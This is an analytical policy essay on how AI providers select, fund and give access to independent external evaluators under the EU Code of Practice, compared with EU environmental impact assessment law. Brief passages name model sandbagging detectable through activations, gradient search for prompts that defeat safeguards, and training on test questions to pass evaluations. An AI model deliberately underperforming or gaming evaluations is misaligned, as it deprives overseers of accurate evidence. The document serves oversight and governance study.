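| PhD, publications or equivalent experience (3.4) | Yes, many papers on software flaws | Yes, through engineering experience | Yes, through engineering experience |
| Published evaluation method (3.4) | Yes, peer-reviewed and widely used | No | No; it published one, but without peer review, and few others use it |
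| Three years' relevant work (3.4) | Yes | Yes, ten years or more for most staff | Yes, for four of the six |
| Expertise in the risk (3.5) | Strong on software flaws, thinner on live networks | Strong throughout | Good on company networks, weak on industrial systems |
| Skill and experience in evaluating models (3.5) | Strong | Fails | Strong |
| Information security (3.5) | Fails; results sit on a shared server and on personal laptops | Strong, with a locked laboratory and vetted staff | Adequate, with separate machines, access logs and a yearly outside check |
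| Confidentiality agreement (3.5) | Will sign | Has signed | Will sign, but keeps control of its findings |

The university group has the strongest credentials, since it is the only candidate with all three. But its test results would include working attack code, and it keeps its results on a server that students from other research groups can log in to. Its credentials don't make up for this security weakness. The group might be able to fix the problem by working entirely on the provider's machines, in the provider's building. It would then need fewer protections of its own, but it would still need rules about notes, phones and what its members may discuss with colleagues. Until those rules exist, the provider would find it hard to argue that the group has appropriate protocols "in place".

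The security firm, by contrast, has two of the three credentials and by far the best security, so a provider in a hurry might well appoint it. But its inexperience could seriously distort the results. Suppose its staff ask the model to break into a test network, the model refuses, and they report that it is incapable of the attack. The model may comply when given a different instruction, or in its helpful-only version. It may also fail on the first attempt and succeed on the fifteenth, or succeed only with the right tools and a few hours to work. In any of these cases, the firm's report would be falsely reassuring, and readers could easily believe it because of the firm's reputation in network security.

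The non-profit has the least impressive credentials, but it is the only candidate that comes close to meeting every condition in Appendix 3.5. It falls short on industrial systems, such as the controls of a power station, which matter because cyber offence in the Code covers attacks on critical infrastructure. The non-profit could bring in a specialist for that part of the work, who would have to meet the same security rules as everyone else. I expect most reviewers would then accept the appointment.

 

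The provider could also ask the university group and the security firm to work together, with the group designing the tests and running them in the firm's laboratory. Under Appendix 3.4, teams are expected to combine different kinds of expertise, and Appendix 3.5 does not rule out a joint appointment. The arrangement would work only if the students kept their laptops out of the laboratory.

If the provider appoints the non-profit, it can keep its explanation in the Model Report short. It should name the four earlier evaluations, describe the relevant experience of the people who did the testing, give the date and result of the last outside security check, and say who covered industrial systems and why the non-profit needed help there. The AI Office could check all of this, but it could not check a statement that the non-profit is "a leading AI safety organisation".

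### How providers chose evaluators in 2026

OpenAI has been the most open provider on this subject. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside safety assessors to work to, including time to fix findings before publication. These are partly working terms, and a candidate's willingness to accept them is no evidence of skill, so a provider should not count it as a qualification.

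In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access similar to an employee's over an extended period. The protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, "cool off periods" and a secure on-site environment, which could help a candidate like the university group.

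OpenAI chose these four evaluators for particular subjects, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a list of approved evaluators. Another provider that hired one of them for a biological evaluation would have to justify that choice without relying on OpenAI's.

In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI set out to show how it had strengthened its approach to safety and security in line with the EU framework. *EU AI Act*, its customer guidance, refers readers to a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how OpenAI's practices align with the Code. Such a general framework can describe how a company selects evaluators, but Measure 7.4 still requires the company to explain its particular choice for each Model Report.

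*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to embed several evaluation organisations across the main risk areas, each "with deep relevant technical expertise". Evaluation organisations have an interest in this proposal, since they would gain from more appointments. But it fits the Code's approach of judging expertise separately for each risk, and the worked example shows how easily a single candidate can leave part of even one risk uncovered.

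On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor hired under this American arrangement does not automatically qualify under the Code. A company that had not begun its search by 6 December would have less than four weeks to read candidates' past reports and inspect their security, which is not long for either task.

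### More specific than EIA, but still no licence

The Code gives much more guidance on judging an appointment than the EIA Directive does. The Directive requires competent experts but sets no further criteria. The Code gives examples of suitable credentials, requires experience of the actual task and adds conditions on security and confidentiality. It also makes the provider explain its choice, which EU law does not require of a developer.

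The Code also partly puts relevance ahead of seniority, as UK practitioners recommend for EIA, because the three years of experience it specifies must be in a directly relevant field. But a doctorate and years of experience are still the easiest items on the list to check, and a hurried provider may check nothing else.

Neither text sets up a licensing system. Some countries keep registers of EIA experts under national law, but the Code has no register of evaluators, no examination and no procedure for barring evaluators from the work. An evaluator that did careless work for one provider can go on to work for another, which may never learn of it.

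Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build 'network of evaluators'* that the Commission's network of evaluators might be used to draw up a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers for companies and the Commission to hire. The network's role was not yet formal. Membership made it easier to get into the 2026 workshop, but it did not certify anyone to test a model. Members with a clear focus on the workshop's topic only had to state that they belonged to the network when they applied.

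The European Commission has gone further for the experts it appoints itself. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it selects them through a call with published criteria and may keep a standing list. Before appointing an expert, it must assess whether that person has, or has access to, information security protocols. Providers can object to an expert with reasons, and the Commission can end an appointment if, for example, the expert fails to protect confidential information. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked for stronger competence criteria when the act was a draft. The final text leaves the selection criteria to each call, so the law still doesn't set a fixed standard of skill.

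EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products provides an example of a formal system for judging whether assessors are qualified. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, some products need an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a Member State has designated for the purpose. *Technical Competence Requirements for CRA Notified Bodies* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the experience and training that such a body's auditors and evaluators will need. A manufacturer can then rely on the designation instead of investigating each assessor itself.

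A similar system for AI evaluators would save providers much work and make careless appointments less likely. But as with EIA experts, a general licence would be weak evidence that its holder can do a particular task. This problem would be worse for AI, because a test method that was excellent for last year's models may be too easy for this year's. If the EU ever licenses evaluators, it would probably have to issue a separate licence for each risk and renew the licences often.

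## Checking that the assessor is independent of the developer

A licence could show that an assessor is skilled, but a skilled assessor can still adjust a conclusion to please whoever is paying. The EIA Directive lets the developer's own people write the report and requires impartiality only from the authority that examines it. The Code also lets the provider's staff run the first tests, but it then calls for a second tester who is independent of the provider.

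### What Article 9a requires

The Directive requires competent authors but does not require them to be independent, so a quarry company may have the report written by its own ecologist or by a consultancy it has used for 20 years. Unless national law is stricter, proving that the developer chose and paid the authors does not establish a breach.

Article 9a, the Directive's rule on conflicts of interest, also dates from the 2014 amendment and requires Member States to ensure that competent authorities work "in an objective manner" and avoid such conflicts. For example, a planning officer who owns land next to a proposed quarry should not handle the application.

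Sometimes the authority is also the developer, as when a county council wants to build a bypass and decides whether to allow it. The Directive permits this, but the Member State must at least ensure "an appropriate separation between conflicting functions" within the administration. The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, but a sensible minimum for the bypass would be that nobody from the roads department helps to examine the report and that the examiners do not answer to the head of roads.

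An authority may also bring in outside specialists, whom Article 9a does not mention. But it could hardly examine a noise chapter objectively with help from the firm that wrote it. A firm that hopes to win the developer's next contract is a less obvious problem, so the authority should ask about such ties before hiring anyone.

Like Article 9a, the Dutch system of independent committees is based on the idea that it is acceptable for a report's author to be biased as long as someone impartial then reviews the report.

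### How a developer can influence its consultants

The consultancy that writes an EIA report usually depends on the developer for its fee and perhaps for its next job. The developer can influence the report in subtle ways. It can choose a consultancy known for reports that cause no trouble, pay for one season of bird surveys where two would be better, or ask after reading the draft whether a "moderate" effect might really be "minor". A consultant who wants more work may downgrade the effect without being asked.

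Judgments are easier to skew than measurements. An estimate of how many eagles will hit the blades on the wind farm ridge depends on how many flights the surveyors counted and on an assumption about how often eagles avoid the blades. Suppose that 100 eagles a year would die if none avoided them. If the author assumes that 98 percent do, the estimate is two deaths a year, and with 99 percent it is one. Changing the assumption by one percentage point lowers the estimate by 25 deaths over 25 years, even though the observations are the same.

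Consultants can answer that professional codes and public scrutiny keep them honest. An ecologist who belongs to a professional institute normally has to follow its code of conduct and may lose her membership if she misrepresents her findings. The public can comment on the report, and people with a sufficient interest can challenge the decision before a court or a similar body. The developer also has a reason to want a sound report, because a successful challenge can cost more than a second season of surveys.

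These protections probably work well against false statements, but less well against optimistic estimates. If competent ecologists could defend either 98 or 99 percent, choosing the higher figure does not break any professional code. A village group may never find the figure in an appendix, let alone realise that it favours the developer. This reasoning is based on incentives and does not show how often consultants give in to them.

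An authority that suspects pressure should therefore examine the report's assumptions rather than who paid for it. It can list the main assumptions, note which side each one favours, and ask for the result under a figure less favourable to the developer. Article 5(3)(c) should allow such a request. If every doubtful choice in the bird chapter helps the developer, that is much better evidence of bias than the developer's payment.

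### What "independent external" means in the Code

In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define an "independent external" person or organisation as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the Signatory or on its subsidiaries or associates. The person or organisation must also be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control" when reaching conclusions or making recommendations. This freedom includes having contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

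The glossary does not explain the three kinds of dependence, so a provider has to rely on their ordinary meaning. An evaluator is financially dependent if it could not easily do without the provider's money. It is operationally dependent if it needs the provider's staff, offices or systems to function, and its management is dependent if the provider appoints or directs the people who run it. The words about control also cover other arrangements, so a wealthy evaluator with its own board would still not be independent if its contract let the provider rewrite the conclusions.

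"Dependence" is narrower than "connection", and the definition does not forbid payment. A ban would be strange, since the code expects providers to appoint evaluators and supply them with resources. But the definition doesn't specify how much payment would make an evaluator dependent. The AI Office's planned scoring method may eventually clarify this.

The definition can be tested on the non-profit from the cyber offence example. The provider assumed it was independent and was ready to appoint it. Suppose this group of six has an income of €1.2 million a year.

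| Tie to the provider | Does it threaten independence? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off fee of €60,000, or 5 percent of a year's income | Probably not | Whether the fee is fixed in advance and payable whatever the findings |
| Fees of €720,000 a year, or 60 percent of income | Yes | How long the non-profit could survive without them |
| Free model credits | Not if it uses them only for the test | Whether it also uses them for other work |
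| A lead tester who left the provider last year | Possibly | Shares, deferred pay, any right to return, and what the tester worked on |
| Hope of testing the next model | Possibly | What the contract promises about future access |

The one-off fee is the easiest case because the non-profit could lose 5 percent of a year's income and keep operating. But if the fee depended on a favourable result, even €6,000 would be too much, because the provider would be paying for the conclusion.

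If the assessor lost a provider that supplied 60 percent of its income, three or four of its six staff could lose their jobs, and all six would know it. The same €720,000 would hardly matter to a company with an income of €500 million. A provider should therefore ask what share of the assessor's income it supplies, and not only the amount. With a large company, it should also ask about the team that does the work, since a small evaluation unit may depend on one client for most of its income even if its parent company has thousands.

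The Code requires the provider to give evaluators an adequate computing budget, and free access for some of the testing after release. Free credits that the non-profit needs for the test therefore cannot be a reason to doubt its independence. But if the provider added another €300,000 of credits for the non-profit's unrelated research, that would be a subsidy worth a quarter of its income.

Having once worked for the provider does not by itself make a tester dependent on it. But a tester who still holds €200,000 of the provider's shares could lose money if a bad result delayed the release, and one on leave with a right to return is still partly an employee. Even without a financial interest, a tester who helped build the model's safeguards would be assessing their own work if they tested them. The non-profit could have that person test something else.

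The hope of future access is the most difficult of the five. An organisation that tests unreleased models needs providers to give it access, so in a sense it depends on them operationally. If the definition counted this as a lack of independence, it would exclude almost every evaluator that specialises in such tests, which can hardly be the intention. But evaluators are still under pressure, because a provider may not let them back in after a harsh report. To reduce that pressure, the two sides could agree on access to the next two models before the evaluator sees its first results, or the provider could promise written reasons if it drops the evaluator. It also helps if the evaluator works for several providers and could keep operating if it lost one.

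The definition covers only ties to the Signatory and its subsidiaries or associates. An evaluator that depends on funding from the Signatory's main rival can therefore meet the definition, even though it may have a reason to be unfair.

The reporting rule also has a gap, because independence is not one of the three qualification conditions in Appendix 3.5. A provider could therefore explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report without mentioning money. It would be wiser for the provider to add a paragraph listing the fee, the fee's share of the evaluator's income and any of its own former employees on the evaluator's team, since the AI Office can ask for this anyway.

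### Publication and retaliation

An evaluator that meets the definition may still do little good if the provider can suppress its findings. Measure 7.4 of the Code requires the provider to include any available reports from its external evaluators in the Model Report, while letting the evaluators keep control over publication. Including a report does not mean the provider endorses it. Measure 7.2 also requires the provider to describe whether and how the evaluators' input informed its decision to go ahead.

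However, the duty to include reports applies only as far as "existing confidentiality" obligations allow. A provider could have an evaluator sign a very broad confidentiality agreement before the test and later use it to keep the report out. The agreement should define what is confidential, such as the model's architecture and customers' data, and state that the evaluator's conclusions are not.

Measure 3.5 gives more detailed protection, but it concerns testing after release. Providers must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access for this testing unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They must also publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. Providers may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. This would rule out, for example, suing an evaluator over a critical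 report or blocking its account.

The protection has conditions. Evaluators must not deliberately:

- disrupt the model's availability without express permission
- misuse users' sensitive or confidential data in breach of EU law
- use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security

They also must not use their findings to threaten anyone, and must follow the provider's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the provider may delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks) from when it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Six weeks is long enough to fix many security flaws, but too short for a provider to wait for interest in the model to fade.

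Retaliation in this sense probably does not include a developer's decision not to invite the evaluator back. Such a decision involves no lawsuit or blocked account, but the evaluator loses the chance to do further evaluations, which it may value most.

Evaluators who test a model before release have less explicit protection. They control publication under Measure 7.4, but the ban on retaliation and the 30-day limit are in the part of the Code on monitoring after release. Their contracts should repeat these terms, which would also count as the "contractual safeguards" that the definition of independence calls for. Measure 8.3 helps a little, because one of its examples of a healthy risk culture is that the provider does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the competent authorities. They must have reasonable grounds and have learned about the risks while working for the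 provider. This wording seems broad enough to include a contractor.

Before release, a provider also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's test runs without express permission, because it could otherwise learn which questions the evaluator asks and train the model to pass them. After release, it may look at the results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but may not train on the test data without permission.

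### AEF-1 and the open letter

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The best known are in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard with a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025.

Joe Bak-Coleman's critical blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) quotes the main rules on independence. Section 2.2 of the standard requires that the provider did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

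AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, whereas the Code treats independence as a condition that an evaluator either meets or does not. The two work well together because a provider can check the facts in a completed checklist against the Code's definition. However, an evaluator can answer every question on the checklist honestly and still be too dependent to meet that definition.

The open letter of September 2026 is stricter on some points. According to the AI Evaluator Forum, the companies that build the most advanced models should not own or govern the organisations they embed as evaluators, or have "other significant commercial business" with them. Evaluators should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings, and should keep full editorial control. The Forum also asks for limits on non-disclosure agreements, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that evaluators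 can count on even after an unflattering report. The funding request goes beyond anything in the Code and is the only one that addresses evaluators' fear of losing the next contract.

The rule on commercial business is simpler to apply than the Code's because it requires checking only whether an evaluator does significant business with the provider apart from the evaluation, not whether the evaluator "depends" on the provider. The rule will sometimes exclude a company that could easily afford to lose that business.

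The letter cites the conditions of AEF-1 as one example of what the industry should standardise, and points to their early use by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The letter now has more than 200 signatories, by Transluce's count. Some of them run evaluation organisations, so they are setting the terms on which others will judge their independence. Transluce is in this position too, since OpenAI has appointed it as an assessor. Evaluators know where the pressure comes from, but they may overlook ties that everyone in their field has.

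### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman thinks this is what happened. On 28 November, his *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) looked at who funds and staffs the Forum's 12 member organisations. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, for instance, had worked for OpenAI, an academic centre and a charity before he co-founded it. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that assess those companies.

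He expected people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he objects to the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever the individuals intend.

Bak-Coleman's point about trust is fair, but it is weaker evidence that donors affect evaluation results. To influence an evaluation, a donor with shares in a provider would have to know about it, care about it and be willing to put pressure on the evaluator. Bak-Coleman shows that the links exist, but not that anyone used them. Under the Code, such a donor would usually not matter, because the donor is neither the Signatory nor its subsidiary or associate. An evaluator that gets most of its money from one such person still has a problem, so a provider should ask the evaluator who its largest donors are and what they own.

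People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1. Five days after his first post, he published a second, arguing that the standard has serious loopholes. He describes a hypothetical evaluator who used to work at the company he is assessing, has given his shares to his sister, and receives a job offer during the evaluation. The evaluator also fears that nobody will invite him back if his report is negative. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

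His strongest objection is about time. The checklist asks whether staff work for the provider "simultaneously", so somebody who left last month can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He gives three real cases:

- In METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was "No".
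- A researcher who had done consulting work for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.

None of these cases shows that a finding was wrong. In the first, Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures section, so METR seems to have told its readers more than the checklist required. But readers should not have to rely on an evaluator's goodwill, and the fix is simple. The question could cover the past four years and include job offers and consulting. A provider can ask candidates this without waiting for a new version of AEF-1.

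Bak-Coleman also notes that section 2.2 does not rule out control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but would not bar the appointment on that ground. The Code's definition has the same gap. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that those ties affect. An evaluator could similarly let a specialist with a conflict of interest advise on the tests but not write the conclusions.

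A checklist is least able to address the objection that evaluators want future access to the developer's models. Every evaluator that wants to work again has this interest, so asking about it would always get the same answer. Contract terms and secure funding are more promising remedies.

Very strict rules on all these ties would also leave fewer people to appoint. Disclosure is a reasonable response to the weaker ties if the questions are good. For the stronger ones, Bak-Coleman quotes a good test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Under this test, staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

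### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest arrangement so far is hard to classify. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting company Accenture would work on "independent evaluation" of Anthropic's models. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic describes this as investment, so it would be wrong to treat the whole sum as a fee to Accenture.

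Anthropic's case for Accenture is that the firm understands how businesses and governments use AI in practice, because it helps them do so in many industries. Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, but will pay for the work directly because neither exists yet.

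The two companies already had close business ties. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, including a practice dedicated to its model Claude and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff in using it. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

This arrangement does not meet the conditions in the open letter, which the Forum published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. A business group and a very large software deployment are "other significant commercial business" by any ordinary reading.

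The answer is less certain under the Code's definition. Accenture has its own management and many other clients, and it could probably survive the loss of Anthropic's evaluation fees. But it also sells services built on Claude, so a finding that Claude is unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's. Whether that counts as financial or operational dependence depends on how much of Accenture's income comes from these services and how easily it could switch to another provider's model. Faculty might also depend on Anthropic far more than Accenture as a whole does.

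METR's test is easier to apply. A reasonable outsider would very likely trust the assessment less after learning that the evaluator has a joint business group with the company it evaluates and trains thousands of its own staff on that company's product. Anthropic deserves credit for being open about the funding, but that openness does not remove the conflict.

Anthropic's standard is similar to the Code's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It listed Accenture, METR and SecureBio among Anthropic's evaluators and announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

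The other evaluators offer Anthropic a way out under the Code. It could rely on METR or SecureBio as the independent external evaluator for the risks in which they are qualified, and treat Accenture's work as an extra. Accenture would then not need to meet the definition at all. If Anthropic wanted to rely on Accenture alone for any risk, it would need to show a good deal more:

- how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic
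- that nobody on the evaluation team earns more when Accenture sells more services built on Claude
- that the sales side of Accenture cannot see or influence draft findings
- that Anthropic cannot end the contract because of a finding
- that Faculty decides for itself what it publishes, after a short and limited check for confidential material

Even then, the AI Office could reasonably ask why Anthropic did not choose someone with fewer ties.

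### Other ways to pay evaluators

Evaluators would not become independent of the developer by working for free. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or only invites one. The company can still limit what an unpaid evaluator reports, and the evaluator depends on the company's goodwill for access.

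*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends several safeguards. Evaluators and companies would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, which the Code does nothing to prevent. People would have to wait before moving between a company and an auditor, in either direction, which would deal with much of Bak-Coleman's objection about recent jobs. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Several of its authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more auditing. But the waiting periods would restrict their own careers, which makes that recommendation more credible.

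An alternative is to pay evaluators from a common fund, so that none gets its fee directly from the company it tests. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pool money in an "AI Assessment Fund", with the first contributions coming from the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Paying evaluators from an industry fund makes them independent of a provider only if the provider does not also choose its evaluator. If providers could still choose, an evaluator known for harsh reports might get no work. The fund would have to assign evaluators itself, or at least give the provider a short list to choose from, and people from outside these companies would have to run it. The industry would still pay the evaluators as a group, but no evaluator would have to please a particular provider to get its next job.

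## Giving evaluators access, information and time

A secure fee and a right to publish are of little use to an evaluator who gets three days with the wrong version of a model. Inadequate access is a much bigger problem for AI than for EIA. An ornithologist who wants to know whether eagles nest on the wind farm ridge can go and look. If a village group doubts her count, it can pay another ornithologist to watch next spring, when the eagles will probably still be there. Even if the developer keeps people off its land, the second ornithologist can watch from a public road.

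An unreleased model runs on the provider's machines, and the provider decides which version outsiders can test, for how long and with which tools. Repeating the test later is also difficult. After release, anyone can use the model, but normally only with its safety measures switched on, and the provider may have changed it since the evaluation.

The closest rule in the EIA Directive is Article 5(4), which requires authorities to make relevant information they hold available to the developer where necessary. For example, a nature agency with 20 years of nest records may have to share them with a wind farm company seeking consent. The reason is that public bodies often know things about a site that the developer does not. An AI provider knows far more about its model than anyone else, so under the Code, information has to go from the provider to the evaluators.

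### What the Code requires

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, Signatories must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. The details are in Appendix 3.4. Samwald and colleagues name several kinds of access to the model there, all of them technical:

- Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next word, or part of a word, before it picks one. If a model refuses to write attack code, its logits may show that it came close to complying.
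- Activations are the numbers inside the model while it processes a text. Evaluators can use them to look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming.
- Gradients show how the model's output would shift if its input or its parameters changed slightly. With them, an evaluator can search systematically for a prompt that defeats a safeguard instead of guessing.
- A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. It can help an evaluator tell a refusal from a real inability.
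- The helpful-only version shows what the model can do when safety training does not get in the way.

The evaluator is entitled to these only "as appropriate", so a provider does not have to hand over gradients for a simple question-and-answer test. The provider must consider the security risk of deeper access and protect the evaluation accordingly, but under the appendix, that risk is not a general excuse for refusing.

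The information includes the model's specification (how the provider intends it to behave) and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. It also includes relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, as appropriate. Training data matters because a model trained on the test questions may score highly from memory. If past results show that the provider's own team got better performance from the model than the evaluator did, the evaluator should usually try harder.

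The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This period has to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing faults in them, running them and analysing the results. A provider that signs the contract on day 1 of a 20-day period and supplies a working login on day 12 has therefore given the evaluator much less than 20 days. Because 20 days is only an example, a shorter period is not automatically a breach, but the provider would need a good reason, which might be that the evaluator is repeating an established test on a similar model. A new method could need longer.

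The evaluator also needs computing power, because a dangerous ability may appear only occasionally. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 5 percent of its attempts. An evaluator that runs 10 attempts has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95^10). With 50 attempts, the chance is 92 percent. But if each attempt takes six hours, 50 in a row would take twelve and a half days, so the evaluator has to run many at once. Under the appendix, the evaluator should therefore get a computing budget that allows long runs, parallel runs and repeats, along with engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look weaker than it is. The provider may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.

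### Keeping the tests secret

It is hard to verify that providers comply with the ban on storing or analysing an evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's permission. Most evaluators work through an API, an interface which their software uses to send prompts to the provider's servers. The provider can read the prompts, and the evaluator cannot see what happens to them after they arrive.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a possible technical solution from a team led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, which builds privacy software. The evaluator could avoid the API if the company gave it the model's weights, but the team knows of no frontier company that has ever handed over unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. The team therefore ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a set of reserved test prompts together on a "confidential" cloud machine, which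 encrypts its memory. This worked for a small, cheap model on a single graphics processor. The test is weaker evidence that the method would be practical for a company's largest model, which needs many processors.

Until it is, evaluators must rely on contracts and the provider's settings. A total ban on logging may be unwise, since a provider has good reason to watch for stolen logins to a helpful-only model. The evaluator could allow automatic abuse detection but forbid anyone who trains the model from reading the logs.

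### After release, and in the Model Report

Under Measure 3.5, evaluators can test certain versions of a model free of charge once it is on the market. They get the marketed version that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, the version with the fewest safety measures, and the chains of thought of both where available. The provider can give access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting everyone download the model. It may give fewer evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures and apply stricter security to it. This access is useful for checking earlier results, but it comes too late to influence the decision to release the model.

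Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe the access and other resources that the provider gave to its own evaluation team and to the external evaluators. The provider can instead have the external evaluators send their part directly to the AI Office at the same time. This seems better, because the evaluators know which requests the provider refused and when their access actually began. Either way, the AI Office can compare the two descriptions. It would probably question a provider that gave its internal team the helpful-only version for three months and the external evaluators the ordinary version for a week.

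### Three levels of access

"Adequate" and "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to reduce this ambiguity by defining three access levels, AL1 to AL3. AL1 is black-box testing, AL2 ("grey-box") adds limited access to the model's internals, and AL3 ("white-box") gives full access to them.

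| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, chains of thought, helpful-only version, versions saved during training, safety filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control of sampling, probabilities of output words, responses of the safety filters | Activations, gradients and logits in full, direct access to the safety filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal results, performance of safety filters | Tool settings, detailed description of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
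| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Main security cost | A malicious evaluator could misuse the helpful-only version | Output probabilities can reveal the model's size and design; leaked bypass methods help attackers | An evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

The drawbacks of AL2 and AL3 are real but manageable, according to the paper. An API can give an evaluator some grey-box and white-box tools while the model's parameters stay on the provider's servers, or the evaluator can work on site. Temporary accounts and records of every file opened also help. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

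They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the release depends on the result. They match these levels, in order, to the Code's standards of best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. On this reading AL1 is the minimum, although they warn that best practice is not always enough to comply. According to the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk. If AL2 is the state of the art, a provider with a much more capable model would be unwise to stop at AL1.

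More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, output probabilities let an evaluator get a precise estimate from fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outputs alone, even if the evaluator has read every document about the training data.

For the cyber offence test described earlier, the non-profit could reasonably ask for AL2. Training the model further on hacking exercises would help show whether it has skills that ordinary prompts do not bring out, but the resulting files would be dangerous, so the non-profit might have to do this part in the provider's building. It would need activations only if the first results suggested the model was holding back. It should also ask to repeat some tests on the final version, because a model can change considerably in the last 20 business days before release.

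### What evaluators have received

The time given to evaluators in 2025 fell short of even the lowest level. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found from Anthropic's own reports that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but can rarely design a new test or repeat a failed one. By January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days, and none had let them try white-box methods on a closed model. The survey relied on public documents, so some companies may have given more time or access than it suggests.

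Evaluators gained more access in 2026, mostly to information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public evidence about how they keep their AI agents under control. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could decide what non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and did not tie it to product releases, so it could cover models in use inside a company but not on sale.

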